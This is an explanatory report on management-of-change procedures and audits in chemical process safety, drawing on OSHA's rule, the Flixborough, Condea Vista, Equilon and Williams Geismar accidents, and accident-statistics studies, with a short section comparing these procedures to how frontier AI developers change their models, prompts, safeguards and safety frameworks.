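# Management-of-change audits and the pace of change at AI developers

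## How management of change works and what its audits check

Management of change (MOC) is a safety procedure for hazardous operations such as refineries and chemical plants. Before anyone makes a change, someone has to describe it, assess its risk, get it authorised and record it. Engineers judge a plant safe based on a particular design and way of running it, and each later modification moves the plant a little further from the one they assessed. The best-known accident involving a modification that nobody had properly assessed is the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England.

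The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made the procedure compulsory in 1992. The rule is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which engineers usually cite as 29 CFR 1910.119. It covers sites that hold more than set quantities of listed chemicals or, with some exceptions, at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. Paragraph (l) covers management of change, and paragraph (o) covers audits.

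Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar problem. They test a model for severe risks, then keep changing the model, its instructions and the protections around it. The US rule requires a chemical plant to have an audit at least every three years. An AI developer can make many changes in that time, and it is unclear whether an auditor could verify that anyone had assessed them. Chemical plants have done this kind of check for decades, so it helps to know how their audits work.

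### One change, from proposal to close-out

At a hypothetical plant, a pump that feeds flammable solvent into a reactor wears out, and its manufacturer no longer makes that model. The nearest available equivalent bolts onto the same pipes but has a larger impeller, the spinning wheel that drives the liquid, so it delivers more flow and can build up more pressure.

Procedures for handling a change request vary by company, but *Introduction to Management of Change*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the usual division of labour. One person, such as a maintenance engineer, proposes the change. Qualified people, normally independent of the proposer, review it and can suggest further precautions. Often somebody outside the review team gives the final approval.

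The reviewers first screen the request to decide whether it counts as a change under the rule. It does, because the new pump exceeds the old one's specification. If the maker still sold the original model, the engineer could have fitted it without any review. The reviewers must also decide how much scrutiny the pump deserves. In guidance appended to the rule, OSHA suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may call for a formal hazard evaluation with approval from operations, maintenance and safety. *Plant modification / Change procedures*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says the choice should depend on the degree of hazard, the extent of the change, the worst accident likely to result and any earlier studies of the same equipment.

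For the pump they choose a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through the plant's drawings section by section and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature went above or below the intended value. Suppose the team finds three problems. Closing a downstream valve while the new pump is running could raise the pressure above what the pipe can bear. With the new pump, filling the reactor for the twenty minutes specified in the written procedure would overfill it. Faster filling would also push vapour out more quickly through a vent shared with a unit some distance away. A reviewer who looked only at the pump would miss the third problem, which is why HSE advises considering all parts of the plant, including those remote from the change.

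The managers approve the pump on condition that the line has a relief valve, the filling time is shorter and use of the vent is limited while the other unit is running. Engineers then update the equipment's drawings and safety information and rewrite the filling procedure. Operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects get training before the pump starts.

The next step is the pre-startup safety review. Someone goes out to the pump and checks that the installation matches the approved design, the relief valve is there, the new procedure is in place and the training has happened. The US rule requires this review whenever a modification is significant enough to change the plant's written safety information. Some follow-up work remains after startup, perhaps a spare-parts list. AIChE describes sorting follow-up work into what must be finished before startup and what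 can wait, then tracking all of it to completion. The company can close the change record, the file that holds the request, the assessment, the approvals and the follow-up, only after all this work is complete.

The legal minimum is shorter than this story. Under paragraph (l) an employer needs written procedures to ensure that people address five matters before any change:

- the technical basis, meaning why the larger pump is needed and why it should work;
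- the impact on safety and health, which covers the pipe pressure, the overfilling and the vent;
- modifications to operating procedures, such as the new filling time;
- the time period necessary for the change, which matters most when the change is temporary;
- the authorisation requirements, meaning who has to approve it.

The paragraph also requires employers to inform and train affected workers before startup and to update the safety information and operating procedures. It does not prescribe a form, a method for assessing the change's hazards or a number of signatures. But OSHA does expect employers to act on their assessments. In the memo *Management of Organizational Change*, Fairfax (2009), the agency's head of enforcement, told inspectors to consider a citation when an employer had carried out a review in response to a hazard but then failed to take the necessary safety actions in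 good time.

### What counts as a change

Management of change depends on the screening step, because a modification that people do not recognise as a change gets no review. The broadest exemption is for replacement in kind, which the US rule defines as a replacement that "satisfies the design specification". *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard* (Keith, 2024) adopted OSHA's current enforcement directive for use by Alaska's inspectors. In the OSHA directive's example, a new gasket needs no review if it meets the original specification, but it does need one if it differs in material, composition, shape, size or design.

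The test depends on a complete specification. If the design file for the solvent pump gave the pipe connections and the motor voltage but left out the maximum pressure, a technician could conclude in good faith that the larger pump complied. European inspectors have slightly different wording. The Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), a guide from the European Commission's science service, counts replacement parts as changes whenever they are not identical to the original. It also exempts adjustments within limits set in advance, such as a stated temperature range. OSHA's guidance likewise lets operators adjust the process within its operating limits, but calls for a change review before they go beyond them.

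Most other changes are in scope. OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, a training sheet produced under a grant from the agency, lists longer gaps between inspections, running a process while some safety systems are out of service, and a new limit on overtime. Its last category is for anything that "feels" like a change and fits nowhere else.

Temporary changes go through the same review and also get an expiry date. OSHA notes in its guidance that they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent without control. The Joint Research Centre recommends a precise time limit, with a new approval for each extension. After a fixed number of extensions, the site must either restore the original condition or document the change as permanent, and someone has to verify that this happened. If the plant had installed the larger pump for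 only six weeks, the change record would need evidence that it was removed.

Emergency changes are harder to fit in because paragraph (l) has no separate track for them and its five considerations apply "prior to any change". The Joint Research Centre advises sites to assess foreseeable emergencies, such as a power loss, in advance, and to write special provisions for unforeseen ones. Companies with such provisions commonly allow a shortened review at first and require the full assessment later. The later assessment is the weak point, because once the danger has passed, nobody needs it to be finished before they can act.

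The US rule also covers organisational changes, but only indirectly. Fairfax explained that a merger, a budget cut or a loss of staff triggers a review only if it leads to a change in process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. For example, fewer operators on a shift may be unable to carry out the existing procedures, so the procedures have to change. A smaller maintenance budget may mean less frequent inspections, and the inspection schedule is itself a procedure. Reshuffling head-office staff who have no operating or maintenance duties does not trigger a review. The Joint Research Centre uses a broader definition and treats the retirement of a key employee, a change of site ownership or a change of management strategy as typical organisational changes in their own right. That definition seems safer, since a retiring engineer can take away knowledge that no written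 procedure contains.

Reviewing changes takes staff time. AIChE observes that sites with a high demand for changes may need more specific procedures and more staff to run them. It also allows lower-risk sites, and those with a sound safety culture, to rely more on trained employees' judgement. A company that wants to make changes faster can therefore either pay for more review or require less, and an auditor would want to know which it chose.

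### Reviews, audits and the five-year check

The organisation making a change carries out a change review beforehand to decide whether to go ahead. In a later change audit, an auditor samples changes and checks whether the reviews took place and were adequate. Signatures and dates can often show whether a review took place. Judging its adequacy is harder, because the auditor has to know enough about pumps to notice that nobody asked about the vent.

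Under paragraph (o), employers must certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance with the whole rule, which has more than a dozen parts, including management of change. The audit cycle, or time between audits, can therefore be no longer than three years. The audit is meant to verify that procedures "are adequate and are being followed". At least one person who knows the process must conduct the audit. The employer must write a report, document a response to every finding and the correction of every deficiency, and keep the two most recent reports.

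Under the rule, the employer audits itself and need not hire an outside firm. In its guidance, OSHA recommends but does not require that whoever leads the audit be impartial towards the area being audited. Inspections by the regulator are separate and much rarer. In Oregon OSHA's *National Emphasis Program (NEP)* (1993), a directive for state inspectors last revised in 2018, the agency acknowledged that it could perform only a limited number of these inspections each year.

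A good audit checks more than documents. Oregon OSHA warned its inspectors that refineries and large chemical plants may have an extensive written programme and still not carry it out sufficiently. OSHA's guidance describes a combination of document review, physical inspection and interviews with plant personnel at all levels. The Joint Research Centre gives similar advice and suggests looking separately at technical, organisational, temporary and extraordinary changes, which makes sense because they can go wrong in different ways.

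Employers must also perform a process hazard analysis, a study of everything that could go seriously wrong in a process and of the controls against it. A qualified team must update and revalidate this analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process, which provides a second, slower check on changes. Keith's directive adds that a significant modification may bring the date forward. The revalidation team examines the plant, whereas an auditor examines the management system, so the team may catch problems that reviews of single changes miss. For example, ten small changes may each pass review and still add up to a plant that the original analysis no longer describes. A team comparing the analysis with the real equipment might also find a change that nobody reported, though possibly years after it was made.

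### Changes that leave no record

In 2004, a consultant whose clients mostly ran ammonia refrigeration systems for food production wrote to OSHA with practical questions about paperwork. The reply, OSHA (2006), is still the basic statement of what a change audit needs. Such letters interpret the rule but cannot add duties to it.

OSHA answered that it expects employers to audit a representative number of their changes, and that they must keep enough records to do so at the next audit. Records of changes to chemicals or equipment become part of the plant's safety information and stay there for the life of the process. Employers need to keep records of changes to procedures only until the next revalidation of the hazard analysis has taken them into account, which can be up to five years but could be only months if a revalidation is due soon. Without the expectation about audits, an employer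 might discard the record of a procedure change before any auditor could select it.

The agency has still not said how many changes make a representative number. The directive that Keith adopted sets no required sample size, although inspectors may ask employers to explain their sampling in terms of statistical validity.

The consultant also asked about a log of changes. OSHA replied that the rule does not require one, but the agency recommended some kind of tracking system, preferably a computer database. If a maintenance manager decides that a new part was a replacement in kind, the management-of-change paragraph does not require the company to keep a file to prove it to an inspector.

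Each answer is reasonable on its own, since nobody wants to file paperwork for every gasket, but together they leave a gap in the audit. Auditors draw their sample from change records, so they cannot select a change that nobody recorded, however large the sample. Suppose the technician had called the larger solvent pump a replacement in kind and fitted it without a request, hazard study or signature. An auditor could read every change record on the site and find them all in order without learning about the pump.

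A compulsory log would solve only part of this. It would let an auditor notice that record 212 was missing from the cabinet, but it would not list a change that never received a number. A file for each replacement in kind would help more, since the auditor could then test whether people were making the screening decision correctly. The auditor would still miss cases where a technician never thought to ask whether the work counted as a change.

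The auditor can start from some other trace of the work. OSHA pointed out in the same letter that employers must keep information on all equipment in the process up to date, including replacement parts, whether or not the replacement was in kind. An auditor could compare the pump's nameplate with the design specification and ask for the change record that should explain any difference. Oregon OSHA's document list for inspectors includes a sample of completed work orders, and an order reading "replace solvent pump" could prompt the same request. These methods work best for physical equipment, because someone had to buy and install it and it is still there to inspect. A shift that has quietly stopped following one step of a procedure leaves much less evidence, so the auditor depends mostly on interviews and on watching people work.

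### What changes at an AI developer

The most obvious thing to change at an AI developer is the model, a very large set of numbers called parameters. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and putting a new one into service is rather like installing new equipment. A replacement pump can be checked against a design specification, but no specification settles how a checkpoint will behave, so "replacement in kind" has no clear meaning for models. People who write AI rules tend to ask instead whether a change is material, which means roughly that it is large enough to alter a conclusion about risk or a commitment. Post-training, the training after the first large run that shapes how a model behaves, resembles a change in process conditions, but a chemist can often calculate the effect of ten extra degrees, while an AI developer mostly has to run the new model and see. The system prompt, the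 standing instructions given to a deployed model, is close to an operating procedure, though a developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and there are no operators to train who might spot a mistake. Safeguards such as misuse filters, monitoring and access restrictions do the job of alarms and relief valves, but plant safeguards like these protect against physical hazards such as solvent vapour, while people deliberately look for ways around a filter. Evaluation procedures, the tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, correspond to a plant's inspection and testing schedule, but an inspector checking the thickness of a pipe knows what to measure, while an AI developer's tests may miss some of a model's abilities. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Its nearest counterpart is the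 plant's own management-of-change procedure, and OSHA's training sheet counts edits to that procedure as changes needing review. But a framework can also set the level of risk at which the developer must act, so by editing it the developer can move the standard against which it judges all its other changes.

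## Accident investigations: Flixborough and later unreviewed changes

Engineers learned to review changes largely from accidents, and investigators' reports are still the most detailed evidence of what can happen without a proper review. Nypro's works at Flixborough made a raw material for nylon. At about 4.53 pm on Saturday 1 June 1974, a cloud of hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, escaped from the plant and exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged nearly 2,000 houses, shops and factories. The government appointed a Court of Inquiry, which heard 173 witnesses and published its findings in *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975).

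### The changes before the explosion

The cyclohexane came from a row of reactors, originally six. Each was 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed downhill through them at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm², several times atmospheric pressure. At some point staff had sprayed cooling water on the outside of the fifth reactor to deal with a small leak. The water contained nitrates from a treatment additive, and nitrates can slowly crack steel under stress. On the evening of 27 March 1974, cyclohexane began leaking from that reactor. By morning a manager had found a crack about six feet long.

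Managers met the same morning and decided to remove the fifth reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. They did not know why the reactor had cracked or whether the other five were cracking too. The Court found that only one person at the meeting, the area engineer Mr Blackman, was seriously worried about this. Nobody there seems to have thought of the pipe as more than a "routine plumbing job".

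The reactor openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow and, if straight, hold the pressure. But the two reactors stood at different heights, so the workshop welded three lengths into a dog-leg, working from a chalk drawing on the floor.

Each end of the dog-leg had a bellows, a flexible section that lets pipework expand as it heats. The pressure pushed on each end of the pipe with a force of about 38 tonnes. These two forces would cancel out in a straight pipe, but in the dog-leg one acted higher up than the other, so together they tended to turn the pipe, and the bellows had to resist with a sideways force. That force was about 2.8 tonnes, which is the 38 tonnes multiplied by the offset between the two forces and divided by the distance between the bellows. The bellows were not designed to take any sideways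 force. Their manufacturer's guide warned against using two of them out of line without proper support, but nobody at Nypro consulted it.

Blackman had sketched supports that would have fixed the pipe to the reactor's base, but nobody installed them and he did not insist. The pipe rested on four scaffold poles meant only to carry its weight during assembly, with nothing to hold it down or stop it moving sideways. Staff then checked it for leaks at 9 kg/cm², although the plant's safety valves would not open until the pressure reached 11 kg/cm². The British Standard called for a strength test above 11 kg/cm². The Court concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April, less than five days after the leak appeared.

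Nypro's engineering staff had changed before the crack. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and the company had not yet replaced him. A colleague with an electrical background coordinated the department in the meantime, and the two most senior managers were both chemical engineers. Nypro knew this was a weakness and had told its engineers that they could ask for help from a Mr Hughes, who worked for a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, one of Nypro's owners. Nobody asked him about the reactor, but he told the Court that he would have kept the plant shut until someone had inspected the other reactors and found the cause of the crack.

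The pipe held for two months. At the end of May, Nypro shut the plant to repair a leak elsewhere, and on 1 June operators began warming it up again. They were short of nitrogen, the inert gas the process depended on for safety, and could not start normal production until a delivery at midnight. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* counts this as a departure from the startup procedure and adds that some technicians had already adopted their own method. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* notes that the shortage would have discouraged operators from releasing excess pressure, since nitrogen would escape with it.

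Late that morning the pressure reached about 9.2 kg/cm², slightly above the intended 8.8, and it probably did so again in the afternoon. The Court refused to blame the control room staff. On the original plant this pressure was harmless, because the safety valves would have opened before it became dangerous. The bypass could break at a pressure below the valves' setting, so a startup practice that had been safe in March was dangerous from April, and the operators had no way of knowing.

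### What a review would have caught

A review would probably have caught the problems with the bypass. Any competent mechanical engineer would have asked for a proper drawing, which would have shown that the two ends of the bypass were at different heights. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, judges that a formal review system, combined with the design standards the Court recommended, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. The missing supports were also fairly easy to spot, and Mundy suggests that a reviewer might have noticed the gap and required supports before the work went ahead.

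A reviewer might also have refused a restart until somebody could explain the crack. The Court thought this would have kept the plant shut for several days, long enough for someone to notice at least some of the pipe's problems, though it could not be certain.

All of this depends on a competent reviewer, and Nypro had just lost the obvious one. If the managers at the meeting had filled in a change form themselves, they could easily have approved the same pipe. The vacancy was itself a change, but Turney notes that the company did not choose it, and that even a modern procedure would not necessarily treat a resignation as a reason for review. The Court advised taking special care over decisions that the missing person would normally have made.

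A review can find only hazards that someone involved already understands or thinks to test for, so the cooling water is the change at Flixborough that a review would most likely have missed. Mundy doubts that reviewers would have spotted the danger unless they included a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes. Nypro's managers had not known about the danger, and the Court suspected that other parts of the chemical industry still did not.

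The startup is harder to judge. Mundy observes that plants run on nights and weekends without full engineering support, so operators may have to decide quickly whether to depart from a procedure. A careful reviewer might have postponed the warm-up until the nitrogen arrived, but one who believed the bypass was sound would have had little reason to object to a pressure of 9.2 kg/cm².

### The dispute over the physical cause

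Investigators found the bypass folded up below the gap between the reactors. They also found a 50-inch split in a nearby 8-inch pipe. Everyone agreed that the main cloud came from the broken bypass, but they disagreed about what had broken it. According to the Court, internal pressure distorted the bellows, and the bypass pipe then buckled and tore free. Dr Cox, an adviser to Nypro, argued that the 8-inch pipe had split first and that a small explosion of its contents had brought the bypass down.

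The Court rejected Cox's theory because it needed a long series of unlikely events, which the Court compared to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. The Court's own explanation was that the bypass had failed under the conditions likely that afternoon. Tests and calculations suggested that this was possible but improbable, and the Court accepted it partly because the only rival explanation seemed much less likely. Within two weeks of the report's publication, Sir Bernard Braine told Parliament that experts were already criticising its account of the cause (Hansard, 1975). A later theory involves another change, Nypro's decision to stop the reactors' stirrers to save electricity, which could have let water settle out and then boil suddenly, jolting the pipework.

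In all these accounts, the cyclohexane escaped from a pipe that nobody had properly assessed, so the argument for reviewing it still holds. But Turney's "almost certainly" relies on the Court's version. If Cox was right, even a well-designed bypass would have had to survive an explosion next to it, and nobody tested whether one could.

### How modification control became a duty

The Court's central finding was that Nypro had introduced "a modification which destroyed its integrity" into a well-designed plant. It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original equipment. It also wanted an officially recognised inspector to examine any pressure system containing hazardous materials after a significant modification and before it went back into use.

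Turney points out that these recommendations do not cover every important aspect of a change. An article in the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, a journal founded in the months after the explosion, went further, advising every site to check spending proposals "however small" for unforeseen effects and to put changes in materials, process conditions and operating procedures through a hazard study. Turney considers this advice extremely close to modern practice.

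Meanwhile the government had set up an expert committee on major hazards. Its work led to rules on notifying the authorities of hazardous installations. These rules were forerunners of the European Seveso Directive and of Britain's current major-accident regulations, which require major-hazard sites to have procedures for planning modifications.

The United States made the duty explicit in OSHA's 1992 rule, and the Environmental Protection Agency later adopted a matching requirement. Flixborough probably influenced the US rules less directly, through the engineering profession. In guidance published in 1989, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body within AIChE, asked companies to explain, review and approve any planned departure from normal practice.

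The Court thought such a combination of errors "very unlikely ever to be repeated". The exact combination may well have been unique, but Turney lists later British accidents that followed poorly controlled changes, at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994 and the Humberside refinery in 2001.

### Two American accidents in 1998

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no power to regulate, described two cases in its safety bulletin *Management of Change* (2001). In both, the change was an improvised way of clearing a blockage.

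In October 1998, workers at the Condea Vista detergent-ingredient plant in Baltimore could not empty a reactor because sludge had plugged the bottom outlet. The sludge came from a change made about three months earlier, when the plant began making its catalyst inside the reactor from powdered aluminium. The aluminium was denser than the powder it replaced and settled where the stirrer could not keep it moving.

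A chemist tested a sample of sludge and found that it reacted with water, giving off heat and an acidic gas. He still chose to dissolve the sludge in water. He and an engineer calculated that a large amount of water, added quickly, would absorb the heat. They watched the reactor's temperature reading rise by 5 to 10°C and level off, then went home. The sensor was in a stagnant pipe, so it did not show the true temperature.

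That evening the shift supervisor phoned his manager and suggested that a short burst of steam might clear the plug, and the manager agreed. The supervisor left a one-line instruction to use steam. The night shift applied steam continuously, and within minutes the reactor exploded, injuring four people.

The second accident killed six people at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, the following month. A storm had cut the power while a drum was filling with hot, tarry oil. By the time the refinery had steam again, the oil had solidified in the pipes and staff could not cool the drum in the usual way. In 1996, staff had added water to a partly filled drum, which led to a torrent of water, oil and coke. An internal team had then recommended written instructions for such cases, but nobody had finished them.

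So the supervisor let the drum stand overnight. In the morning the bottom felt cool, and sensors on the outside read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. He and the operators decided to open it after injecting some steam. They were worried about toxic vapour, so they kept as few people nearby as possible and gave those removing the bolts breathing apparatus. But only the outer layer had cooled. When the drum opened, vapour from the hot core burst into flames. A heat calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool, but no engineer was at the meeting to do one.

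The CSB concluded that neither case was an emergency requiring a rapid decision, and that in each there was time to investigate the problem more thoroughly. At Flixborough, too, the plant was already shut down and cool, and Nypro's engineers rushed because they wanted to resume production. A shortened emergency review would not have been appropriate in any of the three cases.

The CSB drew the broader lesson that a change can need review even if it involves no new equipment. Staff who associated reviews with new equipment had no reason to start one for the drum or the steam. The agency advised companies to set clear limits for normal operation and to train people to ask for a review before going outside them.

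### Williams Geismar: a review on paper

The CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) describes a case in which the company did have a change record. The Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, used a column to separate propylene from propane. Two heat exchangers called reboilers heated the column, with hot water running through tubes surrounded by propane. In the original design, both reboilers ran together. Nothing could close the pipes between them and the column, so the relief valves on top of the column also protected the reboilers.

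The tubes gradually became dirty, and cleaning them meant stopping the column. In 2001 Williams added valves so that one reboiler could run while the other was kept clean on standby. Closing the new valves cut the standby reboiler off from the relief valves. If liquid propane got in and someone then turned on the hot water, the propane would expand with nowhere to go.

On 13 June 2013, a supervisor looking into poor water flow probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler, which had been idle for 16 months. The company thought the reboiler contained only nitrogen, but liquid propane had collected inside. About three minutes later it burst. Its maximum allowable pressure was 300 pounds per square inch, and it failed at 674 or more. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries.

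According to the 2001 records, Williams installed the valves during a shutdown from 4 January to 20 February. It carried out the pre-startup safety review on 1 February but did not begin the change review until 2 March, ten days after the shutdown ended. Managers approved it on 6 April, when the plant had been running with the valves for more than six weeks. The CSB saw this as an attempt to satisfy a regulatory requirement after the fact. Anyone who had found the hazard in March would have had to tell managers that a working plant was unsafe, which is harder than objecting to a plan.

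The review was poor as well. Six departments had to review the valves by ticking "yes", "no" or "n/a" on a checklist, which then went from desk to desk in a folder. The reviewers indicated that the change required neither sealing the valves open nor a formal hazard analysis. They also accepted the existing operating procedures, although the general procedure for starting reboilers assumed that the process fluid was inside the tubes, and in these reboilers it was outside them. Nobody answered the question about relief valves on the pre-startup form, and managers approved the form anyway.

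Williams then had several chances to correct the mistake:

- In 2001, the team doing the plant's periodic hazard analysis considered what would happen if the new valves were closed, but expected only a minor process upset.
- In 2006, the next team recognised that the reboilers might lack protection and suggested locking open at least one valve on each. Staff sealed open a valve only on the reboiler that was running, and in January 2010 the company marked the task complete.
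- In 2008, an outside engineer warned by email that the reboilers lacked protection. Williams assumed that its existing plan to seal the valves would deal with it.
- In 2011, the third team read that both reboilers had sealed-open valves and listed them as a safeguard. Nobody went to look.

Sealing the valve was itself a change that needed a review, but nobody reviewed it. The CSB thinks key staff did not realise the requirement applied. A check of the finished work might have shown that the standby reboiler still had no protection. The seal was also a weak safeguard. Industry guidance assumes that such a seal fails about one time in ten when needed, compared with one in a hundred for a relief valve.

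The US rule would have required about four audits in those twelve years. An auditor who compared the shutdown dates with the date on the change form could have found the late review in minutes. Finding the hazard required knowing where the relief valves were, and finding the missing seal required walking to the reboiler. The CSB notes that the compulsory audit only has to establish basic compliance. It recommended that Williams also assess the quality of its safety programmes at least every three years, using a large share of its past records.

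### No review, a late review and a poor review

The accidents involve three kinds of failure, which differ in how much evidence an auditor could find afterwards. A single accident can include more than one kind.

| Failure | Examples | What an auditor could find later |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The Flixborough bypass; opening the drum at Equilon; the steam at Condea Vista; the sealed valve at Williams | No change record. The auditor needs another trace, such as equipment that differs from the drawings or an entry in a shift log. |
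| Late review | The valves at Williams | A change record with dates that do not fit the dates of the work. |
| Poor review | The valves at Williams; the water at Condea Vista | A record or set of calculations that may look complete. The auditor has to understand the process well enough to see what is missing. |

Some of these placements are debatable. Nypro's managers held a meeting and made a few calculations, but nobody assessed the finished design, so "no review" seems fairer than "poor review". The chemist and engineer at Condea Vista did more, running tests and estimating the heat, but there was no formal hazard analysis and no technical manager to check their plan.

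A late review is the easiest failure to prove, but its lateness does not show whether the change was dangerous. If Williams had completed the same checklist in January, the dates would have been in order, and an auditor who checked only dates and signatures would have passed the review even though the reboiler still had no relief valve.

Case reports cannot show how often an unreviewed change leads to harm. Investigators start from an explosion, so they never study the unreviewed changes that turned out to be harmless, which may be the great majority. The Flixborough bypass was in use for two months without trouble, and the Williams valves for twelve years. If Williams had closed the plant in 2012, probably nobody would have counted its late review as a failure.

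These reports also can't show how much safer reviews make a plant, because a review that prevents an accident leaves nothing to investigate. Investigators know which hazard to look for, while the reviewers in 2001 had a long checklist and no particular reason to worry about the relevant line. When the CSB writes that better analysis could have avoided an accident, it is making an informed judgement that nobody can test. Measuring the benefit would require counting all changes, reviewed and unreviewed, including those that no accident followed.

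## Accident statistics, inspections and audit findings on management of change

Several researchers have taken large sets of accident reports and counted how often each kind of failure appears. Their figures for management of change run from about one accident in 220 to about one in three, a range so wide that the researchers can't all have been counting the same thing. None of these figures supports the claim, often made by safety engineers, that poor change control lies behind most accidents. Flixborough, Condea Vista and Williams fit that claim, but people retell those cases partly because they illustrate it so well.

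### From one in three to one in 220

The highest figure comes from Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*. Baybutt, of the consultancy Primatech, reviewed the CSB's completed investigations and recorded which of 15 common problems each accident involved. "Process changes" were involved in 34% of the accidents, the same share as maintenance, compared with 62% for non-routine operations and 56% for safeguards. The share was 39% where the OSHA rule applied and made a change review compulsory, but with so few accidents the difference amounts to only one or two cases.

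Sources disagree on how many investigations Baybutt used. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) gives 64, but Baybutt's own slides and Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a note on the journal version of the work, give 68. The percentages show that 68 is correct. Baybutt found problems with plant siting in 43% of cases, which matches 29 accidents out of 68. Out of 64, 27 accidents would be 42% and 28 would be 44%. The 34% figure therefore means 23 accidents, 11 of them among the 28 under the OSHA rule.

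Two other American studies do not list management of change among the leading causes. *A preliminary analysis of Key Issues in chemical industry accident reports* (Fyffe, Krahn and colleagues, 2016) used 60 CSB investigations. According to Wang and colleagues, its seven most common factors include design, hazard recognition and preventive maintenance, but not management of change. Wang and colleagues then counted causes in 79 incidents at US chemical plants from 2010 onwards, using CSB reports and companies' internal investigations. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, paid for the work and employed one of the authors. Wang and colleagues sorted the causes under 18 headings, including management of change, but it did not appear in their final ranking of nine.

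That is weaker evidence than it seems, because of how they scored the factors. They looked at three overlapping groups: all 79 incidents, the 36 more serious ones, and the 24 most serious. A factor earned one point for a place in the top five of the first group, two points in the second and three in the third. Design made the top five every time and scored the maximum of six. A factor that came sixth every time would have scored zero, the same as a factor that never occurred. Management of change could therefore have contributed to many of these incidents without appearing in the ranking. Mentzer, one of the paper's authors, also worked on an earlier study by Bhusari and colleagues in which change control was among the six leading factors in chemical-plant accidents, although that result came from only ten accidents.

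Insurers choose which accidents to study by cost. Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, reviewed 100 fires and explosions at refineries, petrochemical plants and similar sites, each with a loss above $50 million. They named up to three management failures per loss. Management of change was among the failures in 14 losses and was the main one in seven, which put it last in their ranking. *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026), the newest count, covers 81 accidents between 2020 and early 2025. The primary factor was the condition of equipment in 22 accidents, human and organisational factors in 19 and operating procedures in 11. The other factors on its list of 18, including management of change, together accounted for the remaining 29.

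The lowest figure comes from eMARS, the database to which European governments report major accidents involving dangerous substances. Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, searched 891 reports going back to 1979 and found four that explicitly involved management of change. In one, someone had used a strainer instead of a filter without any change review, and ethylene escaped.

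Laughland, who had tried a wide range of search words and read more than 100 individual entries without finding anything more, did not believe the result and concluded that the information in the entries was generally very poor. The result is also doubtful because all four accidents happened between 2006 and 2012, and it is very unlikely that European industry went from 1979 to 2005 without one serious accident after a badly managed change. The people who filled in the earlier reports probably didn't use the term.

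### How coding produces such different answers

An accident that follows a change usually fits another category too. The last column of the table lists the most likely alternatives, based on each study's categories.

| Study | Accidents | Result for management of change | Where a change-related accident could go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baybutt | 68 CSB investigations | 34% | Non-routine operations, design |
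| Fyffe and colleagues | 60 CSB investigations | Outside the top seven | Design, standards, hazard recognition |
| Wang and colleagues | 79 US chemical incidents | Outside the top five in all three groups | Design, safeguards |
| Jarvis and Goddard | 100 losses above $50 million | 14% | Safety devices, materials and quality assurance |
| Al-Douri and colleagues | 81 accidents reported to the CSB | Outside the four most frequent | Design, human factors |
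| Laughland | 891 European reports | 0.4% | Any report whose writer did not use the term |

The share of accidents attributed to management of change depends heavily on how many causes a researcher records. Baybutt recorded every problem he could find, an average of five per accident and as many as 13, so his 15 percentages add up to about 490%. His 34% is the share of accidents in which a change played some part, and most of those accidents also count under other headings. Jarvis and Goddard recorded at most three failures per accident and left out any others. The CSB listed seven key issues for the Williams explosion, including management of change, overpressure protection and operating procedures. A researcher who had to pick one could reasonably have picked any of these three.

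The boundaries between categories matter just as much. Jarvis and Goddard put six losses under "availability of safety critical devices" because staff had deliberately bypassed or disabled a protective device. They acknowledge that these could also count as management of change, which would raise that total from 14 to as many as 20. Another eight losses involved corrosion of parts made from the wrong material. Some of those parts were installed when the plant was built, and others during later work that was often undocumented. The later installations closely resemble the case of the solvent pump that a technician wrongly treats as a replacement in kind, but Jarvis and Goddard class all eight losses as failures of quality assurance. They do count three losses in which somebody deliberately chose an unsuitable material as management of change. Their category is therefore weighted towards intended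 changes and misses some that nobody recognised as changes, which are also the ones an auditor is least likely to find.

The term "design" is similarly ambiguous. According to the definition Al-Douri and colleagues use, later modifications to a design often introduce the hazard, so the Williams valves could be a design failure, a change-control failure or both. Baybutt's largest category, non-routine operations, could also include the opening of the drum at Equilon, which the CSB presented as a lesson about management of change.

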